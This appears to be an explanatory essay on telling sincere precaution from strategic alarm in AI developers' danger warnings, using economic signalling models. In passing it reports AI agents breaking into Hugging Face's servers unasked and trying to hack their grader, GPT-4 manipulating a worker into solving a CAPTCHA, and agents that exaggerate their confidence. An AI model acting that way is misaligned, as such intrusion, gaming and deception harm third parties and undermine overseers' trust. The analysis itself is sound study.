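# Tests for Telling Sincere Precaution from Strategic Alarm in AI Developers' Danger Claims

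## What are developers' danger warnings, and why are their motives doubted?

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies also warn the public that such models could cause serious harm. A danger claim is a statement of this sort by a developer about its own system or the kind of AI it builds. Developers have made danger claims for years, and critics have suspected for about as long that the claims serve the companies' interests. The suspicion is hard to settle because a developer usually knows more about its models than anyone else does and also stands to gain from what people believe about them.

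The quarrel intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post on X that called for a pause in development. Soon afterwards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's test agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both welcomed Amodei's proposal.

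In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the American midterm elections were weeks away. On 27 September the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings, in a report that ABC News ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). President Trump had already called the talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China.

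### Four kinds of danger claim

"AI is dangerous" can mean several things, and a check that settles one of them may have no bearing on another.

A capability claim is about what a model can do. Amodei wrote that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world, or deceive people or mount cyberattacks to any significant degree, and that this has totally changed. Anthropic cited its model Claude Mythos's skill at hacking when it withheld the model from general release. Anyone with access to a model can check such a claim by giving it the task. One success proves the ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester prompted the model badly.

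A behaviour claim is about what a model tends to do without being told to. A model's ability to do something is little evidence that it will. Amodei makes a behaviour claim about the Hugging Face break-in when he says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. To check it, an outsider needs the whole record, including the instructions the agents received, what people did along the way, and how many other runs passed without incident.

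An older case shows why that record matters. In 2023 OpenAI published a "system card", a document on a model's training and safety failures, for its model GPT-4. It included a story in which the model got a hired worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's version leaves out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. The episode is closer to a claim about what the model could do when people steered it, but without those details it looks like a machine scheming. Retellings by writers such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari spread the scarier version.

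Some danger warnings are forecasts. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No test of today's models can confirm that. Events during the window he gave, March to September 2027, can test it only partly, because he said "could" and was trying to change what companies do. If nothing happens by the autumn of 2027, he may have been wrong, the precautions may have worked, or such a swarm may have been possible but nobody released one.

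Developers also make policy claims about what governments or companies should do. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of development for companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. A policy claim can fail even if the factual claims behind it are right, because the rule might not reduce the danger, a less burdensome rule might work as well, or the rule might mostly benefit the company that proposed it. Checking a policy claim therefore means arguing about the rule's effects and who bears its burden.

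Amodei makes all four kinds of claim within a few pages of his essay, which is common. A reader who has verified the break-in may therefore feel half obliged to accept the three steps. Two of Amodei's critics kept the claims separate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asked why the AI industry should be the one to police it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI "czar" until March 2026 and who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but rejected the accompanying list of requests.

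### What the developers might gain

The simplest allegation is that fear helps sell AI. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, reasoned that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology able to end civilisation. The implication is that such a technology can also handle routine work like office email. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks the warnings work as a pitch whether or not anyone intends them to. Quanta Magazine made the same point about system cards, which look like the list of side effects that a drug company must print, except that AI companies publish them voluntarily and an alarming one brings publicity they couldn't buy.

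A second alleged motive is to attract investors. Karpf noted that Anthropic was asking for a slower race while winning it. The company was preparing its share sale and telling investors that it saw a market of $30 trillion. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, described a more specific mechanism in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), an abridged version of the Associated Press report. He said that large developers, by presenting themselves as the safest bet, attract both capital and deals with suppliers of computing power such as Nvidia and Google, while smaller competitors go without. Rolfes called this a moat. It requires no law, only investors who prefer to back careful companies.

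The oldest charge is that the companies want to shape the rules, and Sacks has pressed it hardest. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Sacks complained that Anthropic had stirred up a frenzy of state laws that hurt start-ups.

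In September 2026 Sacks turned to the idea of a coordinated slowdown. Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei had conceded that some forms of coordination would need government support. Sacks took this to mean that the companies wanted the law suspended "so you can form a cartel", as quoted in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also objected to replacing product liability, the ordinary rule that a maker pays for the harm its product does, with an approval process. Three days later he suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). In late November, a week after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026) called the listing the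 culmination of a years-long campaign to rig the industry's rules.

Critics from a different political direction allege that talk of extinction draws attention from harms that exist now. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that existential risk was once again crowding out other dangers, such as military AI systems already used to kill people. The companies may also prefer to avoid discussing mass surveillance and data centres' effect on the environment. Atal Ahmadzai (2026) argues in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* that if a model "goes rogue", the blame moves from the company to the machine, and questions about flawed protocols or reckless competition never come up.

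The charge that danger warnings are a distraction only partly fits the September warnings. The Associated Press listed uncontrolled hacking incidents among the awkward subjects that talk of unproven threats draws attention away from, but Amodei built his essay around one such incident and said that similar, less severe ones had happened at Anthropic. This is a weaker objection to Ahmadzai's version of the charge, because a company can discuss an incident at length and still describe it as something the machine did.

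Among these critics, Sacks fears heavy regulation that start-ups cannot cope with, while Ahmadzai fears light regulation that leaves the large companies in charge. Like the developers, some doubters may profit from their position on the danger. Sacks invests in technology companies, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

### How the companies reply

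Anthropic's main answer is that it gave these warnings before it had a share sale to promote. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years, and Amodei cites his own testimony to the US Senate in July 2023. He wrote that Anthropic continued its advocacy even when it was accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. When Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture in 2025, its co-founder Jack Clark called the charge "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rebutted the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

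Developers also answer doubts about their motives by pointing to their conduct. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson for OpenAI, noted that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also said that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, as promised in September, without waiting for a law or for its rivals.

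The fullest defence came from outside the companies. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) examined the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture and called them all clearly false. He argues that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. By his account, over half of them saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. He also argues that the leaders now giving warnings gave them before they had companies. Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology, and in 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke publicly of his fear of an arms race between developers.

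The 2013 record is good evidence against the idea that Amodei invented the worry to sell something, but weaker evidence about his motives in September 2026. A person can hold a belief for thirteen years and still choose when to raise the alarm, or tie the belief to a policy that suits the firm. The survey has a similar limit. It shows that concern about AI is widespread among researchers, but most of the critics' allegations are about what particular companies do with that concern.

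### Mixed motives

A firm may believe its own danger warning and still profit from it. Coxon wrote in his resignation post that the fears of people building AI were "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replied that both the risks and the rewards can be real.

Anthropic's stated strategy depends on caution being good for business. What Amodei calls a "race to the top" is meant to make companies compete on safety, so that careful firms win staff and customers and the others have to copy them. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. If the strategy works, Anthropic will benefit from being cautious, so an observer who finds that it benefited learns almost nothing about why it was cautious.

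Sincere precaution is a warning or product restriction that a developer issues because it believes the danger is real. Strategic alarm is a warning that a developer makes or inflates for the advantage it brings, whatever the developer believes. A company that thinks a danger is modest but describes it as enormous in the month before a share sale is using strategic alarm, even though it believes there is some danger. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the developer would have given the same warning, in the same terms, with nothing to gain, which is a separate question from whether the warning is true.

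### Weighing the evidence

Nobody can observe a company's motive directly, but an observer can take something the company did and ask how likely it would have been if the company's warning were sincere, and how likely if the warning were strategic. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or how many times more probable the action is if the warning is sincere than if it is strategic.

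Suppose a developer delays a product and says the reason is safety. A sincere developer would do this with probability 0.9, and a strategic one with probability 0.3, perhaps because the delay makes good publicity. A sincere developer is then 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 times as likely to delay as a strategic one. Among 100 developers, half sincere and half strategic, 45 sincere ones and 15 strategic ones would delay. Since 45 of those 60 are sincere, an observer who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the developer was sincere should now raise that to 75 percent.

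The general rule uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, which is 75 percent again. A sceptic who began with a 10 percent belief in sincerity, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to 3 to 9, which is 25 percent. Both observers respond correctly to the same delay and still disagree, which partly explains why people like Sacks and Alexander can draw such different conclusions from the same events.

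A developer's failure to delay is also evidence. With the same numbers, a sincere developer fails to delay with probability 0.1 and a strategic one with probability 0.7. The likelihood ratio is 1/7, so an observer who thought sincerity 50 percent likely should lower that to 12.5 percent. If nearly every sincere developer would perform an act, its absence is stronger evidence than its presence.

Much of the September argument looks different when judged by these ratios. That Anthropic and OpenAI stood to profit from their warnings has a ratio close to 1, because a sincere developer in their position would stand to profit too. The timing may count somewhat against them, since a strategic developer would want to speak just before a share sale. It counts for less because a break-in in July and a summer of fast progress made a sincere developer more likely to speak that month too. Sacks's challenge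 to slow down and ask for nothing in return in effect asks for an act with a higher ratio. A strategic developer would probably refuse, but a sincere one might also refuse if it believed that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful, in which case the refusal proves little.

The 0.9 and the 0.3 are judgements that no one has measured for any real company, but they make a disagreement more precise. Two people who argue over whether a delay shows sincerity usually disagree about how often a cynical company would have delayed too, and they can ask each other for that number. Each test in the following sections is judged by how much more often a sincere developer would pass it than a strategic one would.

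## When does a warning from an interested party carry information?

Since the 1970s, economists have built models that show where numbers like the 0.9 and 0.3 in the delayed-product example come from. Each model has a sender, who knows something and has a stake in what others believe about it, and a receiver, who knows less and has to decide what to believe. A developer making a danger claim is a sender. The models differ in what the sender can do besides talk, and the least promising case is a sender who can only talk.

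### Talk alone

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send and that the receiver cannot check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that how much a receiver can learn from it depends on how far the sender's and receiver's interests differ.

Suppose the danger of a new AI model lies somewhere between 0 (harmless) and 1 (catastrophic), with every value equally likely beforehand. Only the developer knows the true value, and the public estimates it after hearing what the developer says. The public wants its estimate to be accurate, while the developer wants it to be 0.1 too high. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the estimate and the one it wanted. Everyone knows about the 0.1, which economists call the sender's bias and which would be zero for a sincere developer.

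The developer can't credibly report an exact level of danger. If the public believed whatever number it heard, a developer that found a danger of 0.5 would say 0.6. The public would work this out and subtract 0.1, so the developer would say 0.7, and so on.

Vaguer messages can survive. Let the developer say only "low" or "high", and let the public take "low" to mean anything from 0 up to some cut-off c, and "high" to mean anything above it. The public's best estimate is then the middle of whichever range it has heard, which is c/2 for "low" and (c + 1)/2 for "high". For neither word to tempt a developer into lying, a developer whose model sits exactly at the cut-off must be equally happy with both. That developer wants an estimate of c + 0.1, so c + 0.1 must lie halfway between the two estimates:

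c + 0.1 = (2c + 1)/4, which gives c = 0.3.

"Low" therefore means 0 to 0.3, and the public estimates 0.15. "High" means 0.3 to 1, and the public estimates 0.65. A developer whose model has a danger of 0.2 would like the public to believe 0.3. Its only available lie, "high", would overshoot that by 0.35, while "low" falls short by only 0.15, so it tells the truth even though there is no penalty for lying.

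A third word would not work. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides, shows why. The condition at each cut-off makes every range longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which here is 0.4. Three ranges would have lengths L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if L is zero. In general, a developer with bias b can use N different words only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows seven words and a bias of 0.05 allows three. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the developer says the same thing whatever it has found and the public learns nothing from it. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof but confirmed the theorem.

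If a chief executive with something to gain puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent rather than 20, the difference probably carries no information. Listeners should treat the estimate only as "high" or "low".

The model also implies that a developer's exaggeration does not leave the public too frightened on average, contrary to the usual picture of hype. In the example, the public estimates 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages to 0.5, the true average. The exaggeration only makes the public's estimates cruder, which hurts the developer too. Jiang shows that both sides would do better with more words available. A developer known to gain from alarm therefore has a selfish reason to look for something more convincing than talk.

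Warnings may carry no information even when a developer's bias is small. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) points out that every cheap-talk model has a "babbling" outcome. If listeners ignore all warnings, developers have no reason to fit their words to the facts, so listeners are right to ignore them. A public that dismisses AI warnings as marketing could keep dismissing them even if developers' interests changed.

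### Admissions against interest

"Low" is more informative than "high". The public can place the danger within a range 0.3 wide after hearing "low", but only within a range 0.7 wide after hearing "high". The developer leans towards alarm, so it says "high" across a wide stretch of cases and "low" only when the danger is small. Wolitzky's intuition is that a sender who leans upwards can credibly "confess" to the lowest value.

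The contrast is sharper if the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is biased. Morgan and Stocken (2003), whose work Jiang summarises, studied stock analysts, only some of whom share investors' interests. They found that analysts could credibly pass on bad news but not good news, because an analyst who wants to promote a stock has no reason to criticise it.

Suppose half of all developers report honestly, the other half always raise the alarm, and a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. All developers raise the alarm if their model is dangerous, and half do if it is safe. An alarm is only twice as likely when the model is dangerous, so hearing one raises a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 50 percent to 67 percent. Only an honest developer with a safe model would say the model is safe, so a listener can believe that statement.

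A developer's statement about danger carries more information when it goes against the developer's interests. If a developer gains from alarm, an informative admission would be "our new model is no better at hacking than the old one". If it wants to sell to nervous hospitals and stay out of court, an informative admission would be "our agents attacked someone's servers". Much of the quarrel between Anthropic and critics like David Sacks is about which incentive Anthropic has. Sacks thinks that Anthropic profits from fear, in which case its warnings should be discounted. If Anthropic mostly stands to lose by frightening people, as its defenders tend to assume, the same warnings are admissions against its interests.

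A developer that leans towards alarm could still be credible when comparing one danger with another. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller always wants a sale, so its praise for either good alone would be worthless, but it has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, the public could believe an alarmist developer about whether cyberattacks or engineered viruses are the worse danger, but only if the developer gains equally from fear of each. Sarah Shoker's complaint that extinction crowds out military AI implies that developers do not gain equally from fear of different dangers.

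### Acts that a faker would not copy

A costly signal is an act that reveals a trait because someone without the trait would not benefit from doing it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced the idea using education. An employer can't see an applicant's ability, but a degree can show it even if studying teaches nothing useful for the job, as long as studying is harder for less able people.

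Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by 100, and the effort of getting one is equivalent to a loss of 60 for an able person and 130 for a less able person. Only the able person enrols, so the employer can infer ability from the degree. Economists call this separating, because the two types act differently. If the course became easier, so that the less able person's figure fell to 80, both would enrol and the employer could no longer infer ability from the degree, which is called pooling. The able person's figure is 60 in both cases, so the difference comes from the effort required of the less able person. Any costly signal likewise depends on how hard it is to send for someone who lacks the quality it is meant to show.

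Suppose a developer withholds a product, citing safety, when releasing it would earn 100. A sincere firm expects the release to cause harm that it counts as a loss of 150, so it withholds the product to avoid ending up 50 worse off. A strategic firm expects no such loss, so withholding costs it the full 100, and it will withhold only if the publicity is worth more than that.

Suppose a firm that withholds a product gives up 100 in sales. If the publicity from withholding is worth 40, a strategic firm releases and only sincere firms withhold, so an observer who sees a firm withhold can be confident that it is sincere. If the publicity is worth 120, the strategic firm withholds too and ends up 20 ahead. Withholding then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of sincerity. Forgone revenue is the income a developer gives up by delaying, restricting or refusing a sale. It is 100 for a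 withholding firm in both cases, so a large amount of forgone revenue is not enough to show sincerity unless it is also larger than what the developer got in return.

Outsiders seldom know what publicity is worth to a firm. An observer who thinks there is a one in four chance that it exceeds 100 should expect a strategic firm to withhold a quarter of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.25 = 4, so seeing the firm withhold raises a 50 percent belief in its sincerity to 80 percent.

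The example also shows how much fear a firm reveals by withholding its product. When publicity is worth 40, a firm withholds only if it expects more than 60 of harm. A firm that expects 50 of harm will release its product despite sincerely believing there is some danger, so a release doesn't prove that a warning was insincere. When publicity is worth 120, a firm withholds even if it expects no harm.

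So far the value of publicity has been fixed, but it may depend on why people are impressed. If they are impressed by the product's power, which is the sales pitch that Michael Serazio described, it doesn't matter whether they trust the firm. If they are impressed by the firm's caution, the publicity is valuable only to the extent that they trust it. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 120 when everybody believes in it and loses value in proportion to their doubts, and that half of all firms are sincere. If every strategic firm withheld, half of the withholding firms would be faking, so the reputation would be worth only 60 and faking would not be worthwhile. If no strategic firm withheld, the reputation would be worth 120 and faking would be worthwhile. Strategic firms do equally well by withholding or not when the reputation is worth 100, which happens when one in five of them withholds.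 The likelihood ratio is then 5. A firm that withholds to look careful is therefore giving better evidence than one that withholds to look powerful, although an outsider may struggle to tell which image the firm is after. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from general release, the announcement could have served either purpose.

### Four ways to pay

Costs also differ in when the sender bears them and whether it can avoid them. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can sink costs by taking a costly action at once, such as mobilising troops, or it can tie its hands with a public commitment, which costs nothing if kept but brings punishment from voters and others if broken.

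Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two cases differ both in when the cost comes and in whether it depends on the government keeping its word. A government incurs sunk costs now, whatever happens, while tied hands impose a cost later and only if it breaks its word. The other two combinations of these features give two more mechanisms. Installment costs come later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs come now, but the sender can recover them by doing as it promised. The examples in the table apply Quek's scheme to an AI developer.

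| Mechanism | When the developer pays | Can it avoid the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | It spends three months testing a finished model before selling it |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, by keeping its word | It promises publicly to stop training if a model passes a set limit |
| Installment costs | Later | No | It signs a contract to fund outside monitoring for five years |
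| Reducible costs | Now | It gets the money back by keeping its word | It pays a deposit that a third party returns after a year without a release |

Quek then ran experiments on how credible people found each kind of signal. With sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a costless one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. Quek studied conflict between states, so applying these results to companies is a guess. If people do judge companies the same way, a developer that makes a small sacrifice can expect to be believed about as much as one that only issues a press release.

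A single act often combines these mechanisms, and the combination can be a weaker signal than one mechanism alone. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that mobilising troops costs money but also makes victory more likely if war comes. This makes bluffing possible where models with only one mechanism rule it out. Similarly, a developer that withholds a model from customers while its own engineers keep using it loses sales but may gain on its competitors.

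Promises have a further weakness, which Patell and Guest (2026) analysed for governments in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They asked how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is a "power shift", where AI makes a country so much richer and stronger that a penalty which looks heavy today may look trivial. The other is a "type shift", where a government's character changes because its leaders are replaced or change their minds. Models of signalling assume that this character stays fixed. Patell and Guest conclude that measures which only convey information will struggle to separate restrained governments from aggressive ones, because an aggressive government could accept the losses and wait. They see more promise in measures that change what the government will want to do later, and in steps that would make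 the threat difficult or impossible to carry out, though both are hard to arrange.

The public shame of breaking a promise to stop at some level of danger might deter a developer with modest revenue but not the same developer when its next model is worth a trillion dollars. New shareholders and managers may not share the founders' fears, and the founders may change too. Even a sincere promise is therefore evidence only of the company's intentions when it made the promise.

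*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to AI companies. "Beneficence signaling" covers all the ways developers can express that their technology and methods are good for society, from ethics principles to outside audits. Rosenstock argues that a statement of good intent signals good intent only if companies that make such statements reliably behave better than companies that don't. Companies can easily send undemanding signals without changing anything, while more demanding ones may be incompatible with surviving in the market. A signal can also become uninformative once companies learn that people reward it. An ethics code or a safety report might have distinguished careful developers when few companies had one, but not after every company copied it. Rosenstock adds that signals can mislead without anyone intending it, so calling an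 act uninformative does not accuse the company of deceit.

### Evidence that others can check

A developer can sometimes prove what it says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of this case to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), who assumed that a sender can keep quiet but can't lie. They found, surprisingly, that keeping quiet reveals what the sender is hiding.

Suppose a test of hacking ability gives a score of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, each equally likely. A developer that gains from alarm can publish its score or say nothing. If the public assumed that silent developers scored 50 on average, those with 75 or 100 would publish to show that their scores were higher. The silent developers would then have 0, 25 or 50, an average of 25, so those with 50 would publish too. That would lower the average to 12.5, and those with 25 would publish, leaving only scores of 0 unpublished.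 The public can therefore treat a developer that hints at frightening abilities but won't publish a score as though it had no frightening result.

Conversely, if a developer that benefits from public calm says its model is safe but won't publish the test, the public should suspect that the model scored high for danger.

This reasoning assumes that the public knows the developer has a result and that the developer can publish it with little harm. Both assumptions can fail for AI. If nobody knows whether the developer ran the test, silence may only mean that it didn't. Publication can also be dangerous, since a full demonstration of a cyberattack shows attackers how to carry it out. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage notes that a developer trying to prove its AI is no threat may have to expose trade secrets, private data or security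 arrangements, and that a general-purpose technology has too many possible uses to check them all. Two of Brundage's remedies are neutral auditors, who confirm a claim without releasing all the evidence behind it, and rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims.

A sincere developer might also withhold an alarming result for safety's sake, because revealing its capabilities could make rivals race harder. *Information Hazards in AI Races* models rivals who trade safety against speed, and finds that revealing capabilities can lower the risk of disaster or raise it. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but may race harder when they learn that they are close.

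How well this argument works therefore depends on the kind of danger claim. Claims about what a model can do fit the assumptions of Grossman and Milgrom best, and forecasts fit them least. Jiang makes the same distinction for company accounts, where the law protects managers' earnings forecasts, so managers risk less by slanting them than by slanting facts that others can verify.

### Spending credibility

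A sender may communicate more honestly over repeated dealings to build credibility, a classic result from Sobel (1985) that *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) summarises. In Sobel's model, the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. An enemy tells the truth while the stakes are small, because a lie would destroy a reputation that is worth more later. When the stakes are high enough, the enemy lies, and the receiver does not trust it again.

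Suppose a false alarm is normally worth 10 to a company, and being believed in future is worth 50. The company will warn honestly. In the month before a share sale, a false alarm might be worth 80, and the same company would give one. Until then, its record would look almost the same as a sincere company's. If a strategic company is honest nine times out of ten on small matters and a sincere one always is, five honest warnings in a row have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7, which raises a 50 percent belief that the company is sincere to 63 percent. A company's record is therefore most informative about new warnings with stakes similar to those of its past ones.

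Arghal and colleagues study an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is of completing a task, but their argument also applies to developers' warnings. They prove that consistently honest reporting can't be an equilibrium. If users took the agent's honesty for granted, they would attribute any failure to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation. Similarly, if the public never doubted a developer's sincerity, it would explain every unfulfilled warning as an honest mistake or a successful precaution. The developer could then inflate its warnings without losing credibility, so some suspicion is necessary to keep it honest.

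The other feature is that the user can learn how good the agent is only by giving it the task. An agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by persuading the user not to assign the task. Similarly, a developer that withholds a model it calls dangerous also prevents the best test of that claim.

### Two laboratories with private alarms

Developers want their warnings to persuade other developers as well as the public, since each is reluctant to slow down alone. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this case. Two competing laboratories each have an early warning system that gives them evidence of coming danger the other can't see. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

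In the model, fear of losing their place in the race can lead both laboratories to require too high a risk before they act, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a safety project costs a laboratory 30 and spares it a disaster that would cost 100. If its rival carries on, the laboratory also loses a lead worth 50. Acting alone is then worthwhile only if the disaster is more than 80 percent likely, but if both act, it need only be more than 30 percent likely. If evidence puts the danger at 60 percent, both should act, but neither does for fear that the other will carry on.

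Each laboratory would gain if the other stopped while it continued, so each has reason to suspect that the evidence the other shares is exaggerated. In the ICML model, a laboratory that discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine all trust in shared evidence. Warnings are most credible when the rival is already close to verifying the evidence itself, although a rival that knows little needs them most. This suggests that developers who want competitors to believe them should help those competitors develop ways to check evidence, such as shared tests or common access to models, well before there is anything to report. The paper also assesses how easily laboratories could manipulate current early warning systems, and offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety argument for a system that might scheme against its developers.

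The delay before deployment makes warnings even harder to check. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose internal capabilities become visible to others only after a lag, when the firms deploy them. During that lag, a warning about an unreleased model is close to cheap talk.

Better evidence of danger might not stop a race between AI developers, even if everybody believed it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes the danger plain to all. In its model, the players become more fearful but keep racing because the winner still takes nearly everything, and a player that rates its own chances above its rival's may even speed up. The warning shot helps only if it leads governments or the players to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for damage. A company that warns of disaster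 and keeps racing may therefore be sincere but trapped by these incentives.

### Where AI companies do not fit

In the Crawford and Sobel example, the public knows that the developer's bias is 0.1. Nobody knows the figure for Anthropic or OpenAI, and outsiders disagree about whether it is positive or negative. If the developer instead wanted the public's estimate to be 0.1 too low, the cut-off would move from 0.3 to 0.7. So "high" means anything above 0.3 when it comes from a developer that leans towards alarm, and anything above 0.7 when it comes from one that leans towards calm. A listener who can't tell which kind of developer is speaking has to interpret "high" as something in between.

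The publicity example has the same gap, because the observer needs to know how much the publicity is worth and how much harm the company expects. The company may not know either. A developer deciding whether to release a new kind of system has to guess at both its sales and its dangers, and if the guess is bad, the choice reveals more about the guess than about the developer's motive.

Developers also speak to several audiences at once, which Wolitzky explains can help or hurt. If a sender wants one listener to believe too much and another too little, a public statement may be honest where private ones would not be, because any exaggeration that pleases one audience hurts the sender with the other. A developer that wants regulators alarmed and investors calm may be in this position. But if the sender shares one listener's interests and is badly at odds with another's, it may be able to speak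 frankly to the first only in private, and its public statements may carry no information. In another study that Jiang summarises, Gigler (1994) looked at managers who want to give good news to investors and bad news to competitors, and who end up giving ranges instead of exact figures. A developer's warning may therefore be vague because the developer wants different audiences to believe different things, even if it has information to share.

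The assumption that a sender is biased in only one direction is the hardest to repair. A developer may want the public to think that AI in general is very dangerous, which makes its product look powerful and might bring rules that burden its rivals. It may also want people to think that its own AI is in safe hands, which makes it the "safest bet" that Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook described. Such a developer profits from overstating the general danger and understating its own, so a warning that follows this pattern is weak evidence of sincerity. Amodei's admission that similar incidents had happened at Anthropic is the part of the September warning that a strategic developer would most have wanted to omit, although he called them less severe.

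## What did the warning cost the developer?

When a developer holds a product back, its supporters tend to quote what it gave up and its critics what it gained, but an estimate of the net cost needs both:

net cost = sales lost during the delay − sales merely postponed − revenue from selected partners − value of the computing power saved − extra publicity

The developer's lost sales are the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned if it had released the product on the day it announced the restriction. This is usually much less than the new product would have taken in, because many customers who can't have it keep paying for the old one. Some of the remaining sales are only delayed. A bank that wants its software checked for flaws may wait two months and then pay the full price, but a shop that wanted an AI system to answer its customers during those two months won't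 pay for that service afterward. The developer may also recover some of the loss by selling the restricted product to a few partners and using the idle computing power for something else.

Publicity is the easiest item to overcount. Releasing a model that beats all its rivals also gets headlines, so the sum should include only the extra attention from withholding it.

The estimate should also be based on the cost the developer could have expected when it made its decision. A company that holds back a product expecting to lose $10 million, and by bad luck loses $1 billion, has shown only that it was willing to lose $10 million for the sake of caution. Later accounts help an outsider guess what a well-informed company could have foreseen.

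### Withholding Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the first model it had publicly called too risky to release, and published Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) the same day. OpenAI had made a similar decision about GPT-2 in 2019. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, reported that around 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, would get access through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing, and only for defensive security work. Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Software makers had fixed only about 1 percent of them at that point, according to Wiblin (2026), in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, so a public release could have given attackers a tool for finding the unfixed ones.

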